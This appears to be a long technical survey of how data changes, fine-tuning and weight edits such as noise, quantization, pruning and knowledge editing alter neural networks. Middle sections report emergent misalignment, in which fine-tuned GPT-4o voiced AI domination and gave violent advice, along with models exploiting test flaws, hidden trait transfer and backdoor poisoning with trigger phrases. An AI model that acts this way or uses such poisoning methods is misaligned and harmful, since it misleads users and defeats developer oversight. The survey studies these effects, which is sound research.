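Ilyas and Engstrom mention a simpler remedy of training for a few hundred steps first and treating the result as the starting point. This fits Kwok and colleagues' finding that networks lose much of their sensitivity very early in training. However, it leaves the effects of the data used in those first steps unpredicted.

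Smoothness can also help an attacker. Engstrom and colleagues used the derivatives to choose changes to a small part of CIFAR-10's training data that lowered test accuracy from 92% to 78%. The best previous attack had lowered it only to 91%.

### How far ahead the derivative works

The effects of data changes are harder to predict in long training runs from scratch. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on a mixture of web text and arithmetic, and tested whether MAGIC could predict the effect of removing data on problems that required adding and then multiplying. In a model with 86 million weights, the derivative grew by 0.4% to 0.5% with each step backwards through training. Over the full 30,518 steps, this growth compounds to a factor of roughly $10^{59}$, while ordinary 32-bit arithmetic cannot store numbers above about $3 \times 10^{38}$.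 Almost 45% of the scores came out as infinite or undefined.

Capping the derivative during the backward pass made every score finite, but the scores' correlations with actual retraining were 0.22 and 0.17 for two seeds, neither distinguishable from chance. This is probably because real differences between runs eventually stop growing, while the derivative describes infinitesimal differences and can grow without bound. After enough steps, it no longer describes any change that a person could make.

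The method worked over short stretches. Lee and colleagues took four checkpoints of a model with 152 million weights, ranging from before it could solve the problems to when it solved most of them, and predicted the effect of removing data from the next 100 steps. The correlations were between 0.86 and 0.99. In the smaller model, the correlation fell to about zero over stretches of 400 steps with smaller batches, though the experiment can't separate the effect of length from that of batch size. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) studied related methods and also found that the learning rate and the length of the run govern the error of the approximation itself.

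An accurate prediction for one training run may be no help in predicting another. Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks of text in runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimizers, and the rankings from different runs had correlations between −0.01 and 0.09. A block that helped in one run had about an even chance of being harmful in another.

Kinds of data behaved far more regularly. Worked examples and simple arithmetic facts appeared among both the most helpful and the most harmful 5% of blocks at more than twice their share of the data, and they did so across runs. When the researchers removed whole categories and continued training, the number of test problems solved (out of 200) changed as follows:

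| Category removed | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Random blocks, for comparison | 148 |
| Worked examples | 0 |
| Simple arithmetic facts | 126 |
| Calculations written as code | 139 |
| Calculations described in words | 144 |

These are averages over three seeds. The worked examples used the same format as the test, so part of their effect may come from teaching the format rather than the arithmetic. Even so, someone choosing data for a new run can learn a lot from the categories and almost nothing from the ranking of individual blocks.

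MAGIC is also limited by the amount of computation it needs. Each test input requires its own backward pass, which takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the total by estimating the effects on many predictions from a small number of these passes.

### Predicting a distribution instead

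In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) try to predict how a change to the data alters the whole distribution of results across training runs. On this view, predicting the effect of a single deletion is "not broken, just noisy", because the deletion shifts the distribution slightly and one retrained model is a poor guide to the shift.

The average prediction can hide effects of changing the training data. In a small regression problem, deleting one example hardly changed the average prediction at a test point but made predictions vary much more between runs. A developer who wants repeatable models would want to keep that example, and might look for other examples whose removal makes runs agree more. In an experiment on MNIST, retraining without such examples reduced the variance, as predicted.

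Influence functions can also be justified mathematically without assuming convexity. If the learning rate shrinks suitably and training settles at a local minimum, then under some further conditions the derivative of the trained model with respect to the data, computed through the training run, approaches the influence function, except for a part along flat directions that depends on the run's history. If training settles at a saddle point, the derivative grows without limit, because an arbitrarily small change to the data can change the direction in which training leaves that point. In a test on a small dataset about concrete, estimates from the derivative and the influence function had a correlation of about 0.9 late in training. The experiments used small networks, so it is still unclear how well the approach predicts the spread of a large model's results.

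### A narrow dataset with broad effects

Fine-tuning a model on a new dataset is also a small change when that dataset is tiny compared with the data the model has already learned from. The best-known case is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025.

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on about 6,000 requests for programming help, each paired with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. According to Nature Asia, the fine-tuned model unsurprisingly wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, but it also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions. Some answers included claims that AI should enslave humanity, and others contained dangerous or violent advice. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

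In control experiments, fine-tuning on secure code didn't produce the effect. Neither did fine-tuning on the insecure code when the user's request explained that it was for teaching, as *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) also recounts. The teaching examples had the same flaws as the original insecure code and differed only in the stated reason for it, so whether the model's behaviour changed across unrelated subjects depended on a few words in each request.

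Effects like this are large, but their direction recurs reliably across random seeds and models. Betley and colleagues trained ten models on the insecure code and six on each control dataset, all with different seeds, and the contrast between the groups held despite variation from run to run. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that later studies found the effect in many model families and sizes, and even when fine-tuning could adjust only a very small set of added weights.

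The exact rate is less certain. The same paper cites work in which the measured rate changed substantially when researchers scored the same answers with a different judge (usually another language model) or a different threshold. Two studies that report rates of 10% and 20% may therefore have found the same behaviour.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tested whether the route taken in training changes the outcome. They fine-tuned a model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice, varying how the learning rate rose and fell. If some schedules led to a different kind of solution, some runs should have learned the financial advice equally well but given safer answers elsewhere. They found no differences of note, and the apparent ones shrank as they tested more questions, as one would expect of sampling noise. In most of their experiments,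 broad misalignment rose as the loss on the narrow dataset fell. They tested the schedules on only one dataset and one model, but the results suggest little path dependence.

Researchers can also partly predict which questions will draw harmful answers from a fine-tuned model. Zhang and colleagues recorded the model's internal signals for each question before fine-tuning and used them to predict how harmless its answers would be afterward. The signals explained 20% to 50% of the variation in harmlessness between questions. They had to train the predictor on some of the fine-tuned model's scores, so the method can't yet replace fine-tuning the model and testing it.

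Nobody has settled why the effect spreads. In some explanations, fine-tuning strengthens a general "persona" that the model picked up from human writing. In others, it undoes earlier safety training. Zhang and colleagues also cite Soligo and colleagues (2026), who compared a solution that misbehaves everywhere with one that misbehaves only on the training topic. By their measures of efficiency and stability, the general solution was much easier to reach. If that is right, gradient descent would tend to find it from almost any seed, which is consistent with how regularly the effect appears.

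Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on answers people had written to chemistry questions online. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but even the most upvoted ones caused some.

### Training data that carry a trait invisibly

Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that training data can pass a trait from one language model to another even when a reader cannot see the trait in the data. They gave a model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write lists of numbers. A second model fine-tuned on these lists showed the same preference. They called this effect subliminal learning, and it generally occurred only when both models had started from the same or closely matched weights.

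A short calculation shows why the shared start matters. Let the first model's weights be $\theta_0 + u$, where $\theta_0$ is the common start and $u$ is a small change that gives it the trait. The second model starts at $\theta_0$ and learns to copy the first one's outputs on some inputs. Near $\theta_0$, the outputs of the two models differ by $Ju$, where $J$ contains the slope of every output with respect to every weight. With a squared-error loss, one gradient step moves the second model by $\eta J^\top J u$, and

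$$u \cdot (\eta J^\top J u) = \eta\,\|Ju\|^2 \ge 0$$

So the step never points away from the first model, whatever the inputs are. If $u$ came from a small gradient step that strengthened the trait, copying the first model's outputs on unrelated inputs will also strengthen the trait or leave it unchanged.

If the second model starts from different weights, its own slopes no longer describe the difference between the two models' outputs, and the guarantee no longer holds. The second model can learn to write the same numbers through weight changes unrelated to owls. In a linear model the slopes are the same everywhere, so the guarantee would hold from any starting weights. The dependence on starting weights therefore comes from nonlinearity, but it is predictable, because a developer who knows which models share starting weights knows where to expect the problem.

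### One instruction in the training prompts

In the insecure-code experiments, the stated purpose of a request changed what the model learned from the answer. Later in 2025, Tan and colleagues and Wichers and colleagues turned this into a technique called inoculation prompting. During fine-tuning, they added an instruction that asked for the unwanted behaviour, such as one telling the model that it was malicious. After they removed the instruction, the model showed less of that behaviour than a model trained on the same answers without the instruction. Anthropic researchers similarly found that, in reinforcement learning, a single line permitting a model to exploit flaws in its tests did not stop the exploits but greatly reduced how much misbehaviour spread to other situations.

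The proposed explanation is that the instruction leaves training with less to change. Suppose the loss on an answer is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives it. Training then pushes up the model's score for that answer in proportion to $1 - p$. This factor is 0.99 if the model would give a harmful answer with probability 0.01, but only 0.1 if the instruction has already raised the probability to 0.9. Training can also make the model follow such instructions more closely instead of making it harmful in general.

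Again the data differ by one sentence, and the effect is large and repeatable. The request for bad behaviour makes the trained model behave better, which surprises many people.

### Corrupted documents as models grow

In a 2025 study, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained language models on data that included documents teaching them to produce nonsense after a particular trigger phrase. They needed a few hundred of these documents, and that number stayed roughly constant across model sizes, although the larger models trained on far more clean text. If 250 documents are enough in a dataset of 10 million and also in one of 200 million, the corrupted share needed falls from 25 per million to about 1 per million.

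A linear model suggests why the number of corrupted documents an attacker needs can stay the same as the number of clean documents grows. Suppose one of the model's inputs is 1 when the trigger phrase is present and 0 otherwise, and the phrase occurs only in corrupted documents. Clean documents then never change the weight on that input. With a learning rate of 0.01, each corrupted document moves the weight 1% of the remaining distance to the value the attacker wants, so 250 of them cover about 92% of the original distance. If the phrase also occurred in clean documents, those documents would pull the weight back, and the attacker would need more corrupted documents as the number of clean documents containing the phrase grew.

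## Changing the weights of a finished model

Developers often round a finished model's weights, delete some of them, or edit a few to correct a factual error. No training follows these changes, so their effect on the loss depends only on the shape of the loss surface around the finished weights.

### The second-order formula

If $\delta$ is the list of changes to the weights $\theta$, then for small changes

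$$L(\theta+\delta)-L(\theta)\approx\nabla L(\theta)\cdot\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta$$

At a minimum of the loss $L$, the gradient $\nabla L$ is zero, so a small change $\delta$ in the weights raises the loss by about $\tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta$, where $H$ is the Hessian of $L$. Along a direction with curvature $\lambda$, this increase is $\lambda/2$ times the squared length of $\delta$.

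Suppose a model has two weights and the Hessian

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}50&49\\49&50\end{pmatrix}$$

The curvature is 99 along (1, 1) and 1 along (1, −1).

| Change to the two weights | Rise in loss |
|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | 0.25 |
| (0, 0.1) | 0.25 |
| (0.1, 0.1) | 0.99 |
| (0.1, −0.1) | 0.01 |

Someone who tested each weight separately might expect a rise of 0.5 from changing both. The actual rise is about 1 if the weights move in the same direction and almost zero if they move in opposite directions.

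A change of the same length as the last two, but in a random direction, raises the loss by 0.5 on average, so random changes are quite harmful in this model. Suppose instead that a model has a million weights, with a curvature of 99 in ten directions and 0.01 in all the others. The worst change of that length still raises the loss by 0.99, but a random one raises it by only about 0.0001, because it lies almost entirely in nearly flat directions. If every weight receives independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average rise is $\tfrac12\sigma^2$ times the sum of the curvatures.

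Nobody can calculate this from the weights alone, because the Hessian also depends on the data. For a model with a billion weights it has $10^{18}$ entries, and *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics of LLMs* (2026) notes that most studies of curvature have used networks with only about 10 million weights. But the most useful figures require only the product of $H$ with a direction $v$, which takes two gradient calculations:

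$$Hv\approx\frac{\nabla L(\theta+\varepsilon v)-\nabla L(\theta-\varepsilon v)}{2\varepsilon}$$

Hutchinson's method estimates the sum of the curvatures by averaging $v\cdot Hv$ over suitable random directions $v$. The Lanczos method estimates the largest curvatures by multiplying by $H$ repeatedly. *Closed-Form Steepest Descent Direction toward Flat Minima* (2026) describes both.

Granziol and Juarev (2026) applied the Lanczos method to an OpenAI language model with about 120 billion weights in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*. They found large negative curvatures in the loss on a sample of encyclopedia text, so the model was not at a minimum and some small changes to its weights would have lowered the loss. They call the result only indicative because they don't know what data OpenAI trained the model on. When a model is not at a minimum, forecasting the effect of a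 particular change requires the slope of the loss as well as its curvature, although the slope's contribution still averages to zero over random changes.

Granziol and Juarev also tested a common shortcut that leaves out interactions between changes in different layers. For a model with 0.6 billion weights, the shortcut's estimate of $Hv$ had an average relative error of 0.94, hardly better than the error of 1 from estimating zero. This is like leaving out the two 49s in the two-weight example.

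### Random noise

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, added random noise to the weights of Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with about seven billion weights, and measured the share of programming problems it solved:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Share solved |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 |
| 0.0015 | 0.86 |
| 0.003 | 0.80 |
| 0.004 | 0.74 |
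| 0.005 | 0.45 |
| 0.006 | 0 |

On mathematics and general knowledge, the scores stayed at 0.84 and 0.76 up to noise of 0.0015. Different random directions gave nearly identical results.

The second-order formula predicts a smooth rise in loss, not a plateau followed by a collapse. Chen and colleagues saw a smooth decline on a test based on the probabilities the model assigned to answers. Scores on ordinary tests behave differently because small shifts in probability often don't change the chosen answer. This may not fully explain the difference, since the noise often changed the model's wording while its final answer stayed correct.

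Larger models tolerated more noise. Among Qwen2.5 models, the 0.5-billion-weight model had hardly any plateau, and the 32-billion model's plateau was nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion model's. The plateau also widened during pre-training, but this doesn't guarantee stability in further training. Kwok and colleagues found that long pre-training sometimes made fine-tuning more sensitive to perturbations.

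Chen and colleagues then searched for the most damaging direction in three models with seven or eight billion weights each. Even the smallest change they tested in that direction destroyed every ability they measured.

A theorem limits the damage from any direction, but only for very short changes. Suppose that noisy copies of a model, with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, have an average score of $p$ on a scale from 0 to 1. If someone shifts the weights by a total length $r$ before adding the noise, the average score is at least

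$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $p = 0.9$ and $\sigma = r = 0.003$, the guaranteed score is 0.61. In a model with seven billion weights, noise of that size has a total length of about 250, so the guarantee covers shifts some 80,000 times shorter than the noise that the model tolerates.

### Random changes that improve a model

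Some random changes make a large model better at a particular task. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, made 500 noisy copies of each of several Qwen2.5 models, with a standard deviation of 0.005. They tested the copies on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The table gives the share of copies that did at least as well as the original:

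| Weights in the model | GSM8K | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0% | 8% |
| 32 billion | 64% | 60% |

If noise only flipped a few borderline answers at random, about half of the copies would match or beat the original. Much of the increase in these figures therefore shows that noise does less harm to larger models. The share of copies gaining at least five percent also rose with size, which is better evidence of real improvement.

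The same noise level, 0.005, roughly halved Qwen2.5-7B's programming score in Chen and colleagues' experiment. Noise that is safe for one task may therefore severely damage performance on another.

Gan and Isola found that the improved copies tended to do worse on other tasks, and that this specialization increased with model size. They used the finding to build a training method that makes 5,000 noisy copies, scores each on 200 training examples, keeps the best 50 and decides each answer by a vote among them. On GSM8K, this raised accuracy from 58.8% to 76.4% for a model with 1.5 billion weights, and from 79.8% to 87.1% for one with 3 billion. The method did not help GPT-2, which has 0.1 billion weights.

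Part of the gain comes from the voting, which also helps models trained in other ways, and part comes from better formatting. When a strict checker graded the 3-billion-parameter model's answers, 19.0 percentage points came from putting correct answers in the required format and 12.3 from solving problems that the original model got wrong.

The rising share of useful changes follows a regular trend, so researchers can roughly forecast it for a model of intermediate size. The trend does not predict which copies will be good, and the method finds them only by testing all 5,000.

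Variety in the training data may explain why useful changes are so common. Gan and Isola trained small networks to continue curves. Adding noise to the weights produced many kinds of continuation in networks that had learned several types of curve, but hardly any variety in networks that had learned only straight lines. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, offer a related explanation. They kept the weights of 18 language models fixed and added one learned list of numbers to the signals in each layer, the same for every input. Average accuracy on 17 tasks rose from 62.0% to 74.6%, matching a standard fine-tuning method. If a model already has most of the ability it needs and lacks only a shift in the right direction, a random change to its weights will sometimes produce that shift.

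### Fewer digits per weight

Rounding weights to fewer digits is called quantization. Engineers usually store a weight in 16 bits. With 8 bits it can take 256 different values, with 4 bits 16, and with 2 bits only four. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, measured how much of a model's above-chance performance survives. These are their results, in percent, for Qwen3 models rounded with a popular method called GPTQ:

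| Bits per weight | 0.6 billion weights | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100.7 | 100.8 | 100.1 | 100.2 | 100.1 |
| 4 | 70.8 | 80.7 | 95.4 | 95.9 | 98.1 |
| 3 | 30.6 | 44.2 | 72.4 | 81.2 | 87.9 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 8.4 |

Size helps a great deal at 3 and 4 bits but cannot rescue a model at 2.

The damage also depends on the task. *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (2026) reports these accuracies for Llama-3.1-8B, a model with eight billion weights, on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing gives 25%:

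| Bits per weight | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 63.4% | 56.8% |
| 4 | 61.4% | 51.3% |
| 3 | 49.1% | 10.2% |
| 2 | 24.2% | 1.0% |

Engineers can calculate part of the damage from the weights alone. Suppose a unit has weights $w$ and inputs $x$, and rounding adds an error $e$ to the weights. The unit's output is then $w\cdot x$ plus an unwanted $e\cdot x$. The ratio of signal to noise, averaged over inputs, is

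$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[(w\cdot x)^2]}{\mathbb{E}[(e\cdot x)^2]}=\frac{\|w\|^2}{\|e\|^2}\times\frac{\mathbb{E}[(\hat w\cdot x)^2]}{\mathbb{E}[(\hat e\cdot x)^2]}$$

where $\hat w$ and $\hat e$ are $w$ and $e$ scaled to length one. The factor $\|w\|^2/\|e\|^2$ requires only the original and rounded weights. The other factor depends on whether typical inputs point along the weights or along the error, so calculating it requires running the model on data. Zhou and colleagues found that using fewer bits mainly reduces the factor that depends on weights alone. That factor cannot explain why the same rounded model does worse on one task than another, since its weights are the same for both.

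The signal-to-noise ratio predicts which version of a model will keep more of its performance, but not how much more. When two versions differed only in their number of bits, the one with the higher ratio kept more in 98.3% of comparisons. For different rounding methods, the agreement was 87% to 89%. For models of different sizes, it was similar when the researchers used the ratio of a typical unit, but no better than chance when they pooled the signal and noise of the whole network.

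The number of bits is a less reliable guide to the effect of rounding. At 3 bits, Qwen3-8B kept 37.9% of its performance with simple rounding and 91.2% with the best method tested. *Towards Green AI* (2026) found that several 8-bit methods mostly kept accuracy within 2.5% of the original. But in *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), the accuracy of Llama-3.1-70B fell from 95.3% to 92.1% at 4 bits and to 65.1% at 8 bits. A related model's accuracy fell from 94.8% to 11.2% at 8 bits. Going by the number of bits, one would expect the 8-bit version to be more accurate than the 4-bit one, so a hospital would have found this problem only by testing the rounded model.

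### Removing weights

Deleting a weight $w_i$ changes it by $-w_i$, so the second-order formula gives a rise in loss of $\tfrac12H_{ii}w_i^2$. A weight is safe to delete if it is small or if the loss is flat in its direction.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, rank weights by their size multiplied by the size of their input. This requires a small sample of data but no retraining. For the squared error in a single layer's output, the ranking is the same as the second-order formula's, because the curvature for a weight is the sum of its squared inputs. *SwiftPrune* (2025) reports that deleting 30% of LLaMA2-7B's weights with this method, roughly two billion, lowered its average score on six tests from 64.1 to 63.7.

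Yet deleting a single weight can ruin a model of the same size. Yu and colleagues discovered such "super weights" in 2024, and Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the test. They measured perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average loss per token. They also measured accuracy on four-choice science questions, where guessing gives 25%:

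| Model | Weights deleted | Perplexity before and after | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.1, 47,951 | 60.6%, 27.0% |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion weights) | 6 | 9.5, 3,543 | 81.9%, 34.3% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.6, 42,024 | 73.3%, 60.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.1, infinite | 80.3%, 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.4, infinite | 80.8%, 25.1% |

Larger models were not clearly better at tolerating these deletions, although they were better at tolerating noise. A multiple-choice test can also miss much of the damage. For example, OLMo-7B still answered most questions correctly even though its perplexity had risen more than 4,000-fold.

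Looking for the largest weights does not reveal which ones are critical. In five other models, Subramanian and colleagues deleted the two largest weights in the type of layer where super weights occur, with almost no effect. The accuracy of Gemma-2-9B, for example, fell from 85.9% to 85.8%. They conclude that not all language models have super weights, but the evidence is weak because they chose the weights in these five models by a different method.

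The method that works for finding weights whose deletion damages the model is to run it on some text and look for weights that produce extreme spikes in its internal signals. In OLMo-1B, the same nine positions produced the largest spikes in all 1,000 text samples. One run is therefore enough to find candidates, but measuring the damage still requires deleting them.

### Editing a fact

Knowledge editing changes selected weights so that a model gives a new answer to one factual question. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) found that a single edit by a method called ROME could make each of three language models collapse, with perplexity above 1,000. The harmful edits mostly concerned subjects that were single common words at the start of the prompt. Researchers noticed this pattern only after trying the edits, but it can now help identify risky edits in advance.

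Other damage is harder to notice. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (Anand, 2026), Qwen2.5-7B received 1,000 edits, one after another or in batches. Anand then asked about 174 facts that no edit had touched, and supplied documents that supported or contradicted the model's original answer. A system can avoid many mistakes by answering only when it is confident, provided that its confidence is a good guide. The last column shows how much the error rate rose under such a policy, averaged over different confidence thresholds:

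| Change to the model | MMLU | Perplexity | Rise in error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.75% | 9.8 | 0 |
| Random noise of matching size | 62.50% | 9.9 | 0.005 |
| Cautious fine-tuning on the new facts | 62.75% | 29.0 | 0.107 |
| MEMIT, an editing method | 60.50% | 11.5 | 0.102 |
| AlphaEdit, an editing method | 27.50% | 30.7 | 0.164 |

Cautious fine-tuning left the MMLU score unchanged but harmed the model's judgment of evidence about 20 times as much as random noise of the same size. When the model had to answer from contradictory retrieved documents, its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 47.1%.

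AlphaEdit is designed to protect unrelated knowledge, but it reduced the model's MMLU score almost to chance. MEMIT did the same to Mistral-7B, though not to Qwen2.5-7B. The models still produced the edited facts correctly every time, so a developer who checked only those facts would have missed the drop.

The damage from MEMIT came from changing five layers together. Anand also applied the changes one layer at a time and measured how widely the model's trust in documents varied between facts. The five separate effects on this variation added up to less than a tenth of the whole edit's effect. Testing the layers separately would have missed nearly all of that effect, much as testing the weights separately gave the wrong answer in the two-weight example.

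Limiting edits to certain parts of a model may prevent much of this. *EngramEdit* (2026) describes a method for models that store some knowledge in a separate table indexed by short word sequences. The method changes only selected entries and penalizes large changes to those that many inputs use. After 5,000 edits, the model kept over 96% of its average score on six general tasks, though its score on one task fell more sharply.

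## What theory predicts for larger models

Random noise and rounding do less harm to larger models, but these changes are made after training. For changes made before or during training, theory can predict the effect of model size in a few cases. The simplest is linear regression.

### Adding parameters to a linear model

Suppose a model has $p$ inputs, each with its own weight, and $n$ training examples. The inputs are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Each label equals a weighted sum of the inputs plus random noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and the squares of the true weights add up to $r^2$. If $p$ is greater than $n$, training that starts with all weights at zero reaches the smallest weights that fit the data.

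*Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* proves what happens when $p$ and $n$ are both large. With $\gamma = p/n$, the expected squared error of a prediction, compared with the noise-free answer, approaches

$$R=\begin{cases}\sigma^2\dfrac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} & \gamma<1\\[2mm] r^2\left(1-\dfrac1\gamma\right)+\sigma^2\dfrac{1}{\gamma-1} & \gamma>1\end{cases}$$

The terms with $\sigma^2$ are the variance, which measures how far noise in the labels moves the predictions. If two models train on the same inputs with independent label noise, the average squared difference between their predictions is twice the variance. The remaining term is a systematic error (squared bias) that both models share. With $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $r^2 = 5$, the formula gives:

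| Parameters per example | Variance | Squared bias | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 0 | 99 |
| 1.01 | 100 | 0.05 | 100.05 |
| 1.1 | 10 | 0.45 | 10.45 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 4.5 | 4.61 |

The variance peaks where the number of parameters equals the number of examples. The problem is ill-conditioned there because the model has just enough parameters to fit every label, and the data barely determine some combinations of weights. Beyond the peak, the effect of a label error can spread over more weights. With a single training example whose $p$ inputs are each 1 or −1, an error $e$ in the label changes each weight by $e/p$ in size. The squares of these changes add up to $e^2/p$, which is also the average squared change in the prediction for a new random input.

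Researchers call the second fall in error, after the peak, double descent. In the table, total error is lowest for a model far smaller than the one at the peak, so double descent doesn't mean that the largest model is best, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also warns. But total error can keep falling as parameters are added if the inputs all reflect a few underlying factors, because each new input then provides more information about those factors.

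The fall in variance also depends on starting the weights at zero. Suppose each weight instead starts at an independent random value with variance $s^2$. Training doesn't change the weights along the $p-n$ flat directions, so their starting values add $s^2(p-n)$ to the variance of a prediction between seeds. If $s^2 = 1/p$, this added variance approaches 1 as the model grows. A larger model is then less sensitive to its labels, but its predictions still vary with the seed.

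### The kernel limit

Very wide neural networks can behave like these linear models. Take a network with one hidden layer of $N$ units:

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}a_i\,\phi(w_i\cdot x)$$

Here $w_i$ and $a_i$ are the weights into and out of unit $i$, and $\phi$ is the nonlinear function. With a squared-error loss and very small steps, the output for any input $x$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{df(x)}{dt}=-\sum_j K(x,x_j)\,\big(f(x_j)-y_j\big)$$

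where $K(x,x_j)$ is the neural tangent kernel's entry for the two inputs. The route to a predictable path has four steps:

1. The kernel is an average over the $N$ units, because each unit contributes one term of size $1/N$.
2. The units start with independent random weights, so the average comes close to a fixed value. Its typical deviation is proportional to $1/\sqrt N$, as with the average of many dice.
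3. Each weight hardly moves. With 10,000 units, a movement of about 0.01 in each weight, multiplied by a slope of about 0.01 and added over all the units, is enough to change the output by about 1. The kernel therefore stays almost constant during training.
4. With a fixed kernel, the equation for $f$ is linear and has no random terms, so the starting outputs determine the entire path.

The starting outputs remain random, however. Each is a sum of $N$ random terms of size $1/\sqrt N$, which has about the same spread at any width. Training removes the differences between seeds on the training examples but not on all other inputs. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) therefore describes the trained network's predictions as draws from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Engineers can remove this randomness by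 subtracting the network's initial output from its later outputs, as *The Eigenlearning Framework* (2021) does in its experiments.

In this limit, training also doesn't change what a network's hidden units respond to. Real networks learn new features, and this ability seems to be a large part of their success.

### The feature-learning limit

Replacing the factor $1/\sqrt N$ in the output with $1/N$, and raising the learning rate to match, gives a different limit. The initial output shrinks towards zero as the network widens, and each unit's weights have to change noticeably for the network to learn anything.

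The units influence one another only through the network's errors on the training examples, which all units share. The network's output is an average over units, so at infinite width these errors change in the same way for every seed. How a unit's weights change then depends only on their starting values. Individual units still differ between seeds, but at each point in training the distribution of weights across units is the same for every seed, and so is the function the network computes.

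When networks of finite width $N$ are trained from different seeds, the standard deviation of their predictions is proportional to $1/\sqrt N$, so quadrupling the width halves it. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2023), in *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations*, checked this by training 1,000 networks with 256 hidden units on one example. The measured variances closely matched the theory. By the end of training, the networks agreed on the training example, but their predictions for a second input still varied.

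For a classifier, this suggests that disagreement falls slowly with size. If two networks' scores differ by a small amount, the networks can give different answers only on inputs where the top two scores are about that close. The share of such inputs should also shrink roughly as $1/\sqrt N$. Reducing disagreement tenfold would therefore take a hundred times the width and, at a fixed depth, about 10,000 times as many weights.

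### When real networks follow the limit

Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, trained networks of many widths and compared them with the widest, which stood in for an infinite one. Width here means the number of channels in an image network or the length of a language model's internal signal for each token:

| Dataset | Training | Width at which loss curves nearly agree |
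|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m (small images) | one pass through 5 million images | 128 |
| ImageNet | four passes | about 512 |
| Wikitext-103 (text) | one pass | about 4,000 |

Engineers routinely use such widths. The agreement held not only for the loss but also for the networks' scores for the correct answer on particular images and words.

Some of the gap between narrow and wide networks is systematic. When Vyas and colleagues averaged the outputs of many narrow networks, the variation between seeds cancelled out, but the average still did worse than a single wide network. A developer who uses a small model to forecast a large one therefore has to correct for this systematic difference as well as for noise.

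These results seem to conflict with those of Summers and Dinneen, whose networks disagreed on about a tenth of test images, but the training procedures differed in an important way. Summers and Dinneen trained on the same images 500 times, while Vyas and colleagues mostly used fresh data. When Vyas and colleagues reused a smaller dataset many times, results on the training images no longer converged with width, although results on test images still did. Theory's predictions for large models therefore depend on how much data the models are trained on.

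### What works against averaging

*Depth.* Each layer passes its random deviations on to the next. Hanin and Nica (2019), in *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel*, studied untrained networks with $d$ layers of width $N$ and a common nonlinear function. They compared the average square of a kernel entry with the square of its average, a ratio that would be 1 without randomness. Apart from constant factors, it is

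$$e^{5d/N}$$

The exponential is 1.05 for 10 layers of width 1,000, but 148 if depth equals width. The kernel therefore stays random when depth and width increase in proportion, however large the network becomes. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) also finds that the main effects of finite width are proportional to depth divided by width. This fits Kwok and colleagues' finding that a wide, shallow network was more stable than a deep one. Modern networks usually add each layer's output to its input, and engineers can keep very deep versions stable by scaling down each layer's contribution.

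The usual proofs give weaker guarantees as training gets longer. They bound the squared difference between the outputs of a network of width $N$ and its infinitely wide counterpart by something like $e^{Lt}/N$, where $t$ is the training time and $L$ limits how fast nearby states can separate. With $L = 1$, extending training from time 10 to time 20 would require a network about 22,000 times as wide for the same guarantee.

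This is only an upper limit, and it may be far too pessimistic. Glasgow and Bruna (2026), in *Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks*, track the difference $\Delta$ between each unit and its counterpart in the infinite network. Leaving out smaller terms, it follows

$$\frac{d\Delta}{dt}=D\Delta-H\Delta+\varepsilon$$

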